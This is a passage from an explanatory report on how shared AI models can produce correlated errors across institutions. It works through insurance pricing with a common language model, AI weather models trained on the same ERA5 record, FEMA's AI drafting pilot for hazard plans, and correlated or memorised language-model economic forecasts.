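If each insurer's pricing error consists of a shared part from the language model and an independent part of its own, the correlation between two insurers' errors is the shared part's fraction of the total variance. For example, if misread documents typically shift prices by 3% and the total error is typically 10%, the correlation is 3²/10², or 0.09. For a correlation of 0.6, the shared part would have to be about 7.7%, which means the language model would have to cause most of the variance in pricing errors.

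Blier-Wong describes an experiment that could measure what is now assumed. Researchers would compare predictions based on one shared model with predictions based on separately trained models, keeping the insured properties, storm scenarios and pricing methods the same. They would then repeat the comparison after each insurer had fine-tuned the shared model on its own claims.

The market average also differs from what customers pay, because many choose the cheapest quote. If the errors are independent and insurers add no margin, the cheapest of the ten quotes averages about 15% below the true cost. Economists call this the winner's curse, since the insurer that wins the customer is usually the one that underestimated the most. At a correlation of 0.6, the quotes are closer together and the cheapest averages only about 10% below the true cost.

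Shared errors reduce the average loss from the winner's curse, but they make the loss less predictable, because the standard deviation of the cheapest quote's error rises from about 6% to 9%. An insurer can add a margin for a loss it expects, but the right margin is harder to judge when insurers' errors move together.

### Why competition can miss a shared mistake

In the roof example, suppose the market contains 9,000 houses with new roofs and 1,000 with old roofs and reports that mention newer gutters. Ten insurers use the same formula and charge exactly the expected cost. Customers always choose the lowest price and split evenly among insurers that tie for it.

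If only one insurer's language model misreads the gutters, that insurer charges $600 for the 1,000 old-roofed houses and its competitors charge $1,080. All 1,000 owners go to the insurer that made the mistake. This is a form of adverse selection, in which an insurer attracts the customers whose risk it priced too low. If all ten insurers misread the gutters, nobody has a reason to switch, and each insures about 100 of the misread houses.

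| What an insurer that misreads the reports would see | It alone misreads them | All ten misread them |
|---|---|---|
| Houses it records as having new roofs | 1,900 | 1,000 |
| Claims it expects in a year | 95 | 50 |
| Claims it will get on average | 120 | 52.5 |
| Average loss in a year | $480,000 | $48,000 |

The insurer that makes the mistake alone will probably notice. Its number of supposedly new roofs nearly doubles, and if its prices were right, it would have less than a 1% chance of getting 120 claims or more. When all ten make the mistake, each expects 50 claims and typically gets 52 or 53. An insurer with correct prices would get at least 53 about 35% of the time, so there is little to notice. (Hail damages many houses at once, so real claim numbers vary more than this, and both mistakes would take longer to show up.)

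The ten insurers together lose $480,000 a year whether one of them makes the mistake or all of them do. In an ordinary year, a shared mistake is less dangerous for each insurer, because it loses 8% of the premiums it collects on these houses, compared with 42% if it made the mistake alone. But the mistake can last much longer when the loss is spread across insurers.

Annual repricing usually helps to correct errors, but it would not correct this one. Each insurer would see that claims on the houses it records as having new roofs were slightly higher than expected, and would eventually raise the price for those houses from $600 to $648. Its premiums would then cover its claims, but the misreading would remain, so owners of new roofs would pay $48 too much and owners of the misread houses $432 too little. Blier-Wong warns that fitting a pricing formula to an insurer's own claims does not automatically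 remove errors that came with the foundation model.

An insurer that read the reports correctly could profit from everyone else's mistake. It could attract the owners of new roofs by charging them $600 while its competitors charged $648. The competitors would keep the misread houses, lose money on them and have to look for the reason. Competition can therefore correct a mistake that nearly all insurers make, as long as one insurer avoids it. This gives insurers a commercial reason to build models such as TravelersLLM, provided those models don't misread the same reports.

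### Customers whom every insurer turns away

Misreadings can also make a house look riskier than it is. Suppose an insurer refuses to cover roofs over 25 years old, and its language model uses the original roof's date instead of the replacement's. The owner can normally try another insurer. The chance that ten insurers all refuse the same person is about one in 10 trillion if each wrongly refuses 5% of applicants independently. But if all ten share a misreading that affects 1% of applicants, at least one applicant in 100 will be refused by every one of them.

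Mistaken refusals are harder to discover than prices that are too low. An insurer that underprices a house can eventually compare the claims with its estimate, but it has no claims record for a house it refused. If a competitor insures that house and earns a profit, the result shows that the refusal was wrong, but nobody collects that evidence when every insurer refuses.

A better shared model could also reduce refusals of cover. Blier-Wong suggests that a model trained on maps and satellite images might identify effective flood protection in a district that insurers had treated as uninsurable. The same model could lead them to raise prices or withdraw cover elsewhere.

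### How much the existing checks would catch

NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (2026) argues that AI does not change insurers' legal obligations, because state insurance laws apply whether people or algorithms make the decisions. Many US states require insurers to file their rating formulas with the regulator. This requirement could make it harder to replace a GLM with a method such as TabPFN, which has no transparent coefficients for a regulator to examine.

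A review of the filing is less likely to catch the misread roofs, because the formula in the filing is correct. An old roof in the example does raise the expected cost by 80%. The mistake is in the roof ages the insurer enters for individual houses, and a reviewer would find it only by checking the source documents.

The actuary who approves the prices could miss the mistake for a different reason. After repricing, premiums cover claims for the houses as a group, so a test of the totals would not reveal it. Blier-Wong distinguishes checking whether a language model has read a document correctly from checking whether its output improves the insurer's predictions. In the roof example, the first check is much more effective. The model has misread the reports for one in ten of the houses that an insurer records as having new roofs, so someone who compares 50 randomly chosen reports from that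 group with the recorded ages has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one misreading. If the rate were one in 100, it would take about 300 reports to have a 95% chance.

This check takes a few days at most, while the claims might not reveal the mistake for years. It works only if the report contains the right answer and the checker can recognise it. A second language model may be a poor substitute for a person, since it may misread the same sentence.

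Besides sharing catastrophe models, American insurers have long relied on rating bureaus, which pool claims data from many companies and publish expected costs that each company can adjust. The best known is the Insurance Services Office, now part of Verisk. A mistake in a bureau's figures can affect many premiums at once.

A bureau's figures have some advantages over a shared language model, though. They draw on more claims than any one insurer has, which reduces the effect of chance, and regulators know where they come from. Imsirovic told the NAIC working group that with AI, each insurer may see only its own dependence on a provider, even if a single weakness could affect many of them. A bureau might not discover the roof mistake either, because if insurers sent it their claims with the misread ages attached, its pooled data would contain the same mistake.

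A shared model makes a misreading easier to fix once someone finds it. Blier-Wong points out that every insurer that adopts the corrected version benefits, but that a correction can also lead several insurers to change their estimates or reduce cover at the same time. Some insurers would take longer than others. Haridas (2026), in *Model Independence Is the AI Strategy Insurers Can't Afford to Ignore*, notes that an insurer that has built a model into its underwriting must retest outputs and rebuild workflows before switching to another.

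If all ten insurers in the roof example adopted the correction before the same renewal season, the price for the misread houses would rise 67%, from $648 to $1,080. The new price would be right, but the owners would have had no warning and could not avoid the increase by changing insurers.

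## Disaster planning: hazard models trained on the same record

An insurer pricing a house and a county planning an evacuation both need to know how bad the weather can get, and both have begun to use AI weather models for part of the answer. Nearly all of these models were trained on the same reconstruction of past weather. If a kind of storm is missing from that record, models from different developers may all underestimate it.

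### How an AI weather model learns

An AI weather model learns from examples, whereas a conventional one calculates the future state of the atmosphere from the equations of physics. The AI model takes in temperature, wind, pressure and other quantities at one moment, at grid points about 28 km apart across the globe, and typically outputs the same grid six or twelve hours later. During training, the developer compares each output with what followed and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. For a ten-day forecast in six-hour steps, the model runs 40 times, with each output becoming the next input.

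AI weather models usually learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Observations from stations, ships and satellites have gaps, so ECMWF filled them by running a physics-based model over past decades and repeatedly correcting it with the observations. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) compares ten AI weather models, including ones from ECMWF, Google, Huawei, Microsoft and NVIDIA. All ten learned mainly from ERA5, though some also used other data.

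Researchers often use ERA5 to evaluate models as well as to train them. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI weather and climate models, required entrants to train their AI components only on ERA5 and then scored the models against it. The paper acknowledges that observations poorly constrain some parts of ERA5, including rainfall and certain climate trends. Such a test counts a model as correct when it reproduces an error in ERA5.

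The record is also short. NVIDIA's FourCastNet model was trained on data from 1979 to 2015, about 54,000 six-hourly snapshots. That is plenty for ordinary weather, but a once-in-200-years event has only about a 17% chance of occurring at a given place in 37 years.

### Who runs which model

| Model family | Developer | Public forecasters | Insurers and their suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | ECMWF | ECMWF has run it operationally since February 2025 | No use documented here |
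| WeatherNext, including GenCast | Google | US hurricane forecasters use one version | AXA has tested two other versions |
| FourCastNet | NVIDIA | Taiwan planned to use NVIDIA's wider platform | AXA and JBA have simulated storms and floods |

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, part of the weather agency NOAA, have adopted Google's WeatherNext Cyclones model, according to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*. Google has run it live since June 2025.

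Insurers need thousands of hypothetical storms to fill gaps in the event catalogues behind their loss estimates. NVIDIA's *AXA Explores AI-Driven Hurricane Risk Assessment* describes how the insurer AXA used a version of FourCastNet to generate hypothetical hurricane seasons. A simulated year takes 12.8 minutes on one graphics processor. JBA Risk Management, which sells flood models to insurers, has worked with the same model family. NVIDIA reports that JBA produced 1,008 versions of the winter of 2023–24 over the Elbe basin, some with river flows 50% above historical values in major cities.

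Insurers and public agencies come closest to sharing a model on NVIDIA's Earth-2 platform. Taiwan planned to use NVIDIA's digital twin of the Earth to predict typhoons, according to Axios' *New Nvidia model could bolster severe weather forecasts* (2024). But the platform also offers models from ECMWF and Microsoft, according to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Takes The Open Road In AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), so two users of Earth-2 may be running different models. The overlap is even smaller with Google's models, because AXA tested them for research and used different versions from the one the hurricane forecasters use.

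These cases show insurers and public agencies relying on the same training record, but none shows an insurer and an agency basing decisions about the same place on the same AI weather model. Some newer methods are intended for both from the start. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) until a weather model turned it into a storm with a track like Hurricane Sandy's and an even lower central pressure. They propose using such storms for emergency planning and insurance hazard assessment. If a county and its insurers both took their worst case from the same set of these storms, both would miss whatever the set left out.

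### Training a model without the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested how well an AI weather model forecasts storms stronger than any in its training record. A gray swan is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the record. Rather than wait for one, the researchers removed strong cyclones from ERA5 and retrained FourCastNet from scratch.

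The researchers measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They trained five models on each of five training sets, for 25 models in all. They tested the models on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hectopascals (hPa), which they treated as Category 5, the highest class.

| Training set | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of the Category 5 storms |
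|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Random | A quarter of the snapshots, none with a strong cyclone | About as good as the full set |
| No strong cyclones | Every snapshot with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, also a quarter | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| No strong Western Pacific cyclones | The same, in that ocean only | Clearly better there than with no strong cyclones at all |
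| No strong North Atlantic cyclones | The same, in that ocean only | Clearly better there than with no strong cyclones at all |

The random set shows that having less data did not cause the failure. When the researchers started a forecast from a storm already stronger than any in the reduced record, the models trained without strong cyclones predicted that it would weaken, and nothing in their output indicated an error. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all of these models' forecasts stayed above 980 hPa for five days, while almost all forecasts from the full and random sets reached Category 5.

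The usual quality checks didn't reveal the problem either. The models trained without strong cyclones forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of strong cyclones as well as the other models did. An agency and an insurer that tested such a model on average accuracy would both have approved it.

The results are more encouraging when strong cyclones are missing from only one ocean's record. Models trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones still forecast some of them, and for three of the 13 test storms there they did about as well as models trained on the full record, apparently because they had learned from strong cyclones elsewhere. Storms outside the tropics with equally low central pressures did not help, because a different physical process drives them. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* describes a similar transfer for the unprecedented rainfall in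 Dubai in 2024, which AI models could forecast from comparable events in other regions. For planners, an event that is new to one region may therefore be less of a problem than one with no close match anywhere in the record.

Sun and colleagues tested only one early model, which takes little compute to train. They expect other models to fail in the same way because they learn in the same way, but did not show this.

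Sun and colleagues warn that a long AI simulation may contain no reliable information about storms stronger than those in its training data. An insurer that simulates ten thousand years of storm seasons could therefore still be limited by about forty years of real data. AXA's simulations of Hurricane Milton reproduced the storm's track but somewhat underestimated its surface winds, and NVIDIA says the output needs a bias correction before it is suitable for risk assessment.

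### Comparisons on record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used real events in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than any in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for that grid cell and calendar month. In 2020 this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can account for thousands because it covers many cells.

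HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, had smaller errors on record-breaking weather events than Google's GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and the Chinese model FuXi at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew nearly in proportion to how far an event exceeded the old record, as if each forecast had a soft cap near the old maximum.

But a score that counts only the days when a record was broken favours a model that predicts too many records. Zhang and colleagues ran further tests to allow for this, and HRES still came out ahead. Zhang also co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which looked at the false alarms more closely. These are its figures for 2022, for forecasts one to ten days ahead.

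| | Heat records missed | Heat-record forecasts that were false | Wind records missed | Wind-record forecasts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora (Microsoft) | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |

HRES missed fewer records than any of the AI models but raised more false alarms for heat. The top-ranked model depended on how heavily the score penalised each kind of mistake. After the researchers adjusted for these tendencies, all four models carried roughly the same information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather carried somewhat less.

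An invented example explains the difference. Suppose a town's record is 40°C and ten outcomes are equally likely next Tuesday: eight at 37°C and two at 42°C. Many AI weather models learn by minimising squared error, which is lowest when they forecast the average, here 38°C. Even a perfect model of this kind would not forecast a record, despite the 20% chance of one. A single run of a physics-based model produces one of the ten outcomes, so it forecasts a record 20% of the time, and those record forecasts are wrong four times out of five.

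Both problems shrink if a model produces many possible outcomes (an ensemble), because about a fifth of them will then show the record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared ensembles on heat in 2022 and found that the AI models did better. Between 39% and 45% of heat records, depending on the lead time, were hotter than every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the ECMWF figure to between 9% and 16%, but the corrected ensemble still did worse than the AI models on broader scores.

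This complicates Nguyen's suggestion, in an essay for the Society of Actuaries, that AI models suit mid-range events and physics-based models suit extremes. For heat, choosing between a single forecast and an ensemble seems to matter at least as much as choosing between AI and physics. An agency and an insurer that each take one best-guess map from different AI models may miss the same heatwave, even if both models work as intended.

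*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), a study from AXA and the French research institute INRIA, tested AI ensembles on tropical cyclones. WeatherNext 2 forecast storm positions better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But both WeatherNext 2 and GenCast made peak winds too weak for much of the forecast. Google had fine-tuned the two models on ECMWF's operational data, in which cyclones are stronger, yet their storms still resembled the weaker ones in ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance does not prove that ERA5 caused the bias, but it is consistent with the earlier evidence that fine-tuning may not override what a base model has learned.

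Training on a second source of data may help more. Google trained WeatherNext Cyclones on a dedicated cyclone database as well as atmospheric data, and the model's forecasts of storm strength beat those of specialised regional models, according to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*.

### Whether the models miss the same events

Few studies have measured directly whether AI weather models make the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the models forecast record-breaking weather at the same places and times. The forecasts of every pair of models were positively correlated, and they concluded that the models tend to err on the same events, perhaps because they share training data. However, two models that correctly forecast the same records would also be correlated, so the test does not isolate shared errors.

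Garg and colleagues ran ten models from 30 starting dates and measured the errors in their forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa pressure level, a standard measure of large-scale weather about 5.5 km up. The average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.51 after one day and 0.60 after seven. By the formula for the effective number of models, the ten were equivalent to about 1.8 independent models after one day and 1.6 after seven.

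They also found that the models erred in the same direction during extreme weather. In the Texas freeze of February 2021, all the models' five-day forecasts were too mild, especially where the cold was more unusual. The results for heat were less uniform. ECMWF's AIFS showed this tendency in the freeze but almost none of it in the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest.

Garg and colleagues attribute the high correlations mostly to the limits of predictability rather than to ERA5. These limits make some cases hard for every model. In the example of the town, two perfect models would both be 4°C too low if the temperature reached 42°C.

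Separating the two explanations would require the errors of a physics-based model on the same days, but Garg and colleagues deliberately left such models out. They also started every forecast from ERA5 and scored it against ERA5, which hides any error the models inherited from that record. The true shared error could therefore be higher than they measured, and the part due to shared training could be much lower.

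In Biegert and colleagues' table, Pangu-Weather caught about 4% of wind records, GraphCast 9% and Aurora 10%. Even if no two models caught the same record, all three must have missed at least 77% of them. If their misses had been independent, all three would have missed about 79%. The joint failures on wind therefore come mainly from each model's own high miss rate, and replacing one of the three with another would have helped little.

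The same calculation gives a much wider range for heat records. The share that all three models missed could be anywhere from 25% to 70%, and would be 42% if their errors were independent. The study does not report the actual overlap, but anyone with the forecasts could count it.

### How independent a physics-based model is

Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and AI models side by side, and some evidence supports this. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) combined ECMWF's AI ensemble with the physics-based ensemble of the Met Office, Britain's weather service. The blend improved forecasts of temperature and wind at sites across the United Kingdom, especially where the two models made different kinds of errors.

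Physics-based models may also be better at predicting whether several places will be hit at once, which matters a great deal to planners. *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) reports on an AI model that forecast weekly sea levels at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast. The model was skilful at each gauge, but its predictions of how the gauges vary together were worse than random draws from past data. In experiments with a simplified atmosphere, AI models had this weakness and physics-based models did not. Training the AI models on more data did not remove it.

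Two towns that each flood in one year out of ten will flood together once a century if the floods are independent, and once a decade if the same surges always hit both. If a model confused these situations, an insurer that covers both towns and an agency with one rescue team for the two would be badly prepared. Even a careful check against each town's own record could miss the mistake, because each town floods equally often in both situations.

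Still, a physics-based model is only partly independent of the AI models used alongside it. Most AI models start each forecast from an estimate of the current atmosphere made with a weather service's physics-based model. In the comparison by Biegert and colleagues, HRES and the three AI models all started from the same ECMWF estimate. If sparse observations over an ocean miss a developing storm, every forecast starts without it. ECMWF also used its physics-based model to produce ERA5, so training on ERA5 passes that model's assumptions to the AI models.

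Weather services shared satellites, stations and much of their physics before AI. Even so, an agency that stopped running its physics-based model to save money would lose one of its few partly independent forecasts.

### Language models and local disaster plans

Language models also help write disaster plans. FEMA's *Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities (PARC) Pilot Project* describes a trial of generative AI for drafting hazard mitigation plans, in which local governments set out their main hazards and how they intend to reduce the damage. The trial was one of three AI pilots in a programme run by the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department. FEMA chose its Regions II and VI for the trial because their communities are varied.

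FEMA's description covers the pilot's purpose but not its results or whether the tool went into regular use. The pilot is therefore evidence that an agency considered a common drafting tool for many communities, but not that plans became more alike or left out the same hazards.

Emergency managers are interested in more than AI chatbots. StateScoop's *Aspen Digital initiative aims to bring practical AI tools to emergency management* describes a project evaluating a wider range of technologies for state and local agencies, including disaster planning tools.

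State, tribal and local governments need an approved hazard mitigation plan to receive certain kinds of non-emergency disaster aid, including funds for mitigation projects, according to FEMA's *Hazard Mitigation Plan Requirement*, an archived page from 2016. They must update the plan and resubmit it to FEMA every five years.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 counties have towns below slopes that a wildfire has burned bare. If each county's planners write their own plan and have a 20% chance of overlooking floods after fires, about eight plans will omit them. A reviewer of all 40 plans will see the hazard in most of them and ask the other counties why it is missing. Now suppose all 40 counties use one drafting tool that covers wildfire and flooding in separate chapters and never connects them. If only two counties add the missing hazard themselves, 38 plans will omit it, and the two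 complete plans will look unusual to the reviewer.

Such an omission is harder to find than the misread roof ages in the insurance example. Every sentence in the 38 plans may be accurate, so a reviewer who checks them against their sources will find nothing to correct. The reviewer needs a list of hazards from another source, such as the county's disaster records or a geologist who knows the slopes.

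FEMA approves the plans, and the pilot was meant to help communities write plans that meet its requirements. If those requirements do not mention floods after fires, a tool built to satisfy them could produce plans that omit the hazard and still be approved.

Correcting the tool would not change the plans already in force. If counties renew their plans evenly over the five-year cycle, then three years after the correction about 15 of the 38 would still have plans that omit the hazard. A weather model's forecasts can be checked every day, but a county may not learn that its plan omitted a landslide risk until a landslide occurs.

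## Economic forecasting: language models asked the same question

Economic forecasters, unlike disaster planners, can check their predictions against official figures every month or quarter. This should make it easier to test whether different language models make the same mistakes. Researchers have run several such tests since 2025, but the results need careful interpretation. All forecasts of an event are compared with the same outcome, which makes their errors look alike, and some models' training data already included the outcome.

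### What central banks use language models for

In 2026, central banks use language models mostly to turn text into data for their economists, and less often to produce forecasts directly. *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking*, by Araujo, Bruno and colleagues, gives many examples. Denmark's central bank analyses job advertisements to follow demand for skills, and Romania's uses ChatGPT to help measure the tone of financial news. The central bank of the Philippines found that indicators built from domestic news can improve its inflation forecasts. Central banks also compile official statistics, where AI agents could look for suspicious figures and estimate missing ones. The paper has little on finance ministries. It is the overview to *Data science in central banking* (2026), a collection from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own.

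Economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) used ChatGPT to score the commentary in monthly business surveys, and the scores made GDP forecasts more accurate, according to *ChatGPT analysis improves GDP forecasting, ECB study finds* (2025). But a central bank's "AI forecast" need not come from a language model. *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026) describes a quantile regression forest that the ECB has used since late 2022 to help forecast inflation. It combines many decision trees to estimate a range for inflation from about 60 economic variables.

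Many central banks still make limited use of AI. In Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report*, their economics departments rated its impact on their work three out of five on average. In another survey, described in finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks*, more than 60% of central banks said AI tools did not yet support their core operations. For now, a language model's mistake would probably affect an official forecast through an input such as a sentiment score, much as a misread roof age affects an insurance premium.

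### Three models and 568 questions

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested whether language models make the same mistakes when they forecast directly. The test used 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" and calculated

error = forecast probability − outcome

where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro concluded that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise". By the effective-number formula, three forecasters with that correlation are worth about 1.2 independent ones (Spiro gives 1.3).

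Much of that correlation could come from the outcomes. Suppose that two forecasters predict a series of coin tosses. Both know that the true probability of heads is 0.5, but each adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. For one toss they might say 0.45 and 0.60. If the coin lands heads, their errors are −0.55 and −0.40, and if it lands tails, +0.45 and +0.60. Either way, the errors point in the same direction, because the outcome lies on the same side of both forecasts. Over many tosses,

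correlation = outcome variance / (outcome variance + noise variance) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) ≈ 0.96

The two forecasters have no fault in common, yet their errors are more strongly correlated than those of Spiro's models.

The problem arises even when the forecasters have no skill. Suppose two people write down random numbers between 0 and 1 without reading the questions, and half the answers turn out to be yes. The noise variance is now 1/12, and the correlation between their errors is 0.75. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore not enough to tell whether the models share a flaw or are independent, because forecasters with a real bias in common could have the same correlation.

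Spiro compares the 0.77 with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among people. This comparison is fair only if both figures come from the same calculation on the same kind of question. On yes-or-no questions like these, people's errors would probably correlate well above 0.3 too.

The figure of 1.2 independent forecasters is correct in the narrow sense that averaging the three models would reduce the variance of their errors only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. But if most of the remaining error comes from chance in the events themselves, replacing one of the models would not remove it.

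All three models overestimated the probability of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault. An average overestimate that large over 568 questions is too big to be chance. It is also separate from the correlation, which a constant bias does not affect.

### Measuring similarity without the outcome

One way to avoid the shared-outcome problem is to replace the outcome with the best available estimate of the probability beforehand. The Metaculus crowd would be a reasonable choice, since its average squared error on Spiro's questions was 0.084, about half that of the best model. A researcher would subtract the crowd's forecast from each model's forecast and correlate the differences. In the coin example, where the best estimate is always 0.5, this correlation would be zero. Spiro already had the crowd's forecasts, so the calculation needs no new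 data. (As with the human ratings of résumés, mistakes by the crowd would make the models look somewhat too similar.)

Another way is to compare the forecasts only with each other. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use a standard identity for the average of several forecasts:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

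The last term measures how much the forecasters disagree and doesn't depend on the outcome. Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, and the event happens. Their average squared error is 0.10, their disagreement is 0.01, and the squared error of their average is 0.09.

Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic compared five models on 113 Metaculus questions about events in 2025 that came after the models' training data ended. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts. Grok 4 and a model Mantic had fine-tuned for forecasting differed more from the others.

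The researchers then looked for the best combination of five forecasts, which contained two from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Excluding Grok lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50% gets 0. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because another model could take its place. Grok ranked only third on its own, so its value to the group came mostly from how its forecasts differed from the others.

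These gaps are small, and the researchers chose the combination using the same 113 questions they scored it on. They also gave every model the same research notes for each question. Institutions that do their own research might get more varied forecasts from the same models.

Disagreement is a limited measure because two forecasters can agree either by sharing a mistake or by both being right. In *AI and Financial Fragility*, McClellan (2025) measured how closely eight language models' predictions of share prices moved together, which shows whether the models might buy and sell at the same time. McClellan did not measure the predictions' accuracy, so the results don't show whether those trades would be mistakes.

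### Whether the models have influenced human forecasters

A bias that language models share would matter more if people copied it. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first after 1 February 2023, and estimated how far the crowd had moved towards the models' forecasts after allowing for its movement towards the eventual outcome.

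The estimate was 0.023, meaning that if the models' forecast was 30 points above the crowd's, the crowd moved about 0.7 points towards it. The effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the 95% confidence interval includes moves of up to 2.2 points. With 179 questions, the study had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough for the usual 80% chance, but the standard formula gives about 1,300.

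The dates also limit the result. By February 2023, ChatGPT had been available for only two months, and the models in Spiro's test came out later. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled forecasters and had little reason to defer to a chatbot. The study is therefore weak evidence about a ministry economist who has used language models every day for several years. Some evidence comes from stock markets, where people may rely on the models more. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites a finding that orders for the shares of hard-to-read firms became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch.

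Spiro also suggests that the models learned their biases from people. Before ChatGPT, the crowd's average errors on five topics had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' errors. But five topics are very few, and the correlation may again arise partly because both sets of forecasts were compared with the same outcomes. If unusually few of the 16 technology questions ended in yes, both people and models would seem to overestimate technology.

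### Models that have already seen the outcome

Spiro asked the models in 2025 about events that went back to 2019, so they may have memorised some of the answers from their training data. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as likely cases of memorisation, and the correlation hardly changed when they were excluded. Memorisation is still a serious problem for measuring how well a model forecasts.

Economists usually judge a forecasting method with a back-test. They pick a past date, fit the model to the data available then, forecast the next few quarters and compare the forecasts with what happened. Refitting a conventional model for each date takes little compute. A language model's training text normally covers the whole period, and retraining the model for every date would cost far too much.

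Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o whether quarterly GDP growth would exceed 2.5% and told it to ignore everything after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before that cutoff and 98.0% for quarters after it. After October 2023, when its training data ended, it was right only 40% of the time, though there were few such quarters to test.

Removing names and dates from a text does not reliably stop a model from recognizing it. GPT-4o identified the furniture company Ethan Allen, and the correct quarter, from the transcript of an investor call after the researchers had masked names, places, dates and figures. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also proved that a model's past forecasts cannot reveal its forecasting ability once it has seen the outcomes. A correct forecast may come from skill or memory, and a model that has stored the answer may still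 give a wrong forecast because it is following an instruction to play a forecaster of the time.

*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), a paper by two economists at the Bank of Russia, presents a way to detect the problem. A typical prompt sets the date as 15 May 2005, gives figures for growth, inflation and interest rates, and forbids any other knowledge from after May 2002. The model must then predict the US central bank's interest rate a year later. Kimi K2 answered 5.0%, the actual rate on that day in 2006, and gave a sensible explanation that drew on the 1990s.

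One such answer could come from good reasoning, so the researchers repeat the question with the same economic figures but a date far in the future. A model that relies only on the figures should give the same range of forecasts for both dates, but none of the models they tested did. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers another way to estimate whether a model's apparent skill depends on memorisation.

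Memorisation can mislead several institutions at once, even if they choose different models. Suppose that a central bank, a finance ministry and an insurer each test a different developer's model on 40 past quarters, and adopt it if it correctly predicts whether growth rose or fell in at least 30. A model that guessed would pass about one time in 900. But if all three models have memorised the GDP figures, they will all pass, even if none can forecast. The results would seem to confirm one another, but they would only show that all three developers trained on the same published statistics.

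### Forecasts made before the figures came out

The surest protection is to collect forecasts before the outcome exists. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* for 16 American indicators officially released from December 2025 to May 2026. Every hour, four language models with web search produced a nowcast, which is an estimate of a figure for the current or just-completed period before its publication. The researchers compared these nowcasts with the Bloomberg consensus, the median estimate of a panel of professional economists.

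GPT-5 roughly tied with the consensus on a score that gives more weight to releases that usually move share prices. The other three models did slightly worse. All four had trouble when an indicator suddenly reversed. The table shows the three clearest cases, as percentage changes from the previous month.

| | Durable goods orders, February | Industrial production, March | Retail sales, March |
|---|---|---|---|
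| Official figure | −1.4 | −0.5 | +1.7 |
| Bloomberg consensus | −1.2 | +0.1 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5 | −0.50 | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.25 | +0.19 | +0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.50 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| Qwen3-80B | +0.89 | +0.15 | +0.60 |

In each case, all four models erred in the same direction. The economists did too, though by less, which suggests that the figures partly surprised everyone. But a surprise in the official figure can't explain why the models were also all on the same side of the consensus each time. Zhao and colleagues attribute the misses to the models' tendency to follow the recent trend.

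If each model were equally likely to fall above or below the consensus, independently of the others, all four would be on the same side one time in eight. Three such cases in a row would be unlikely by chance, but the researchers selected these cases because the models had missed together. They would need to count how often the models missed together across all releases to show how common the problem is.

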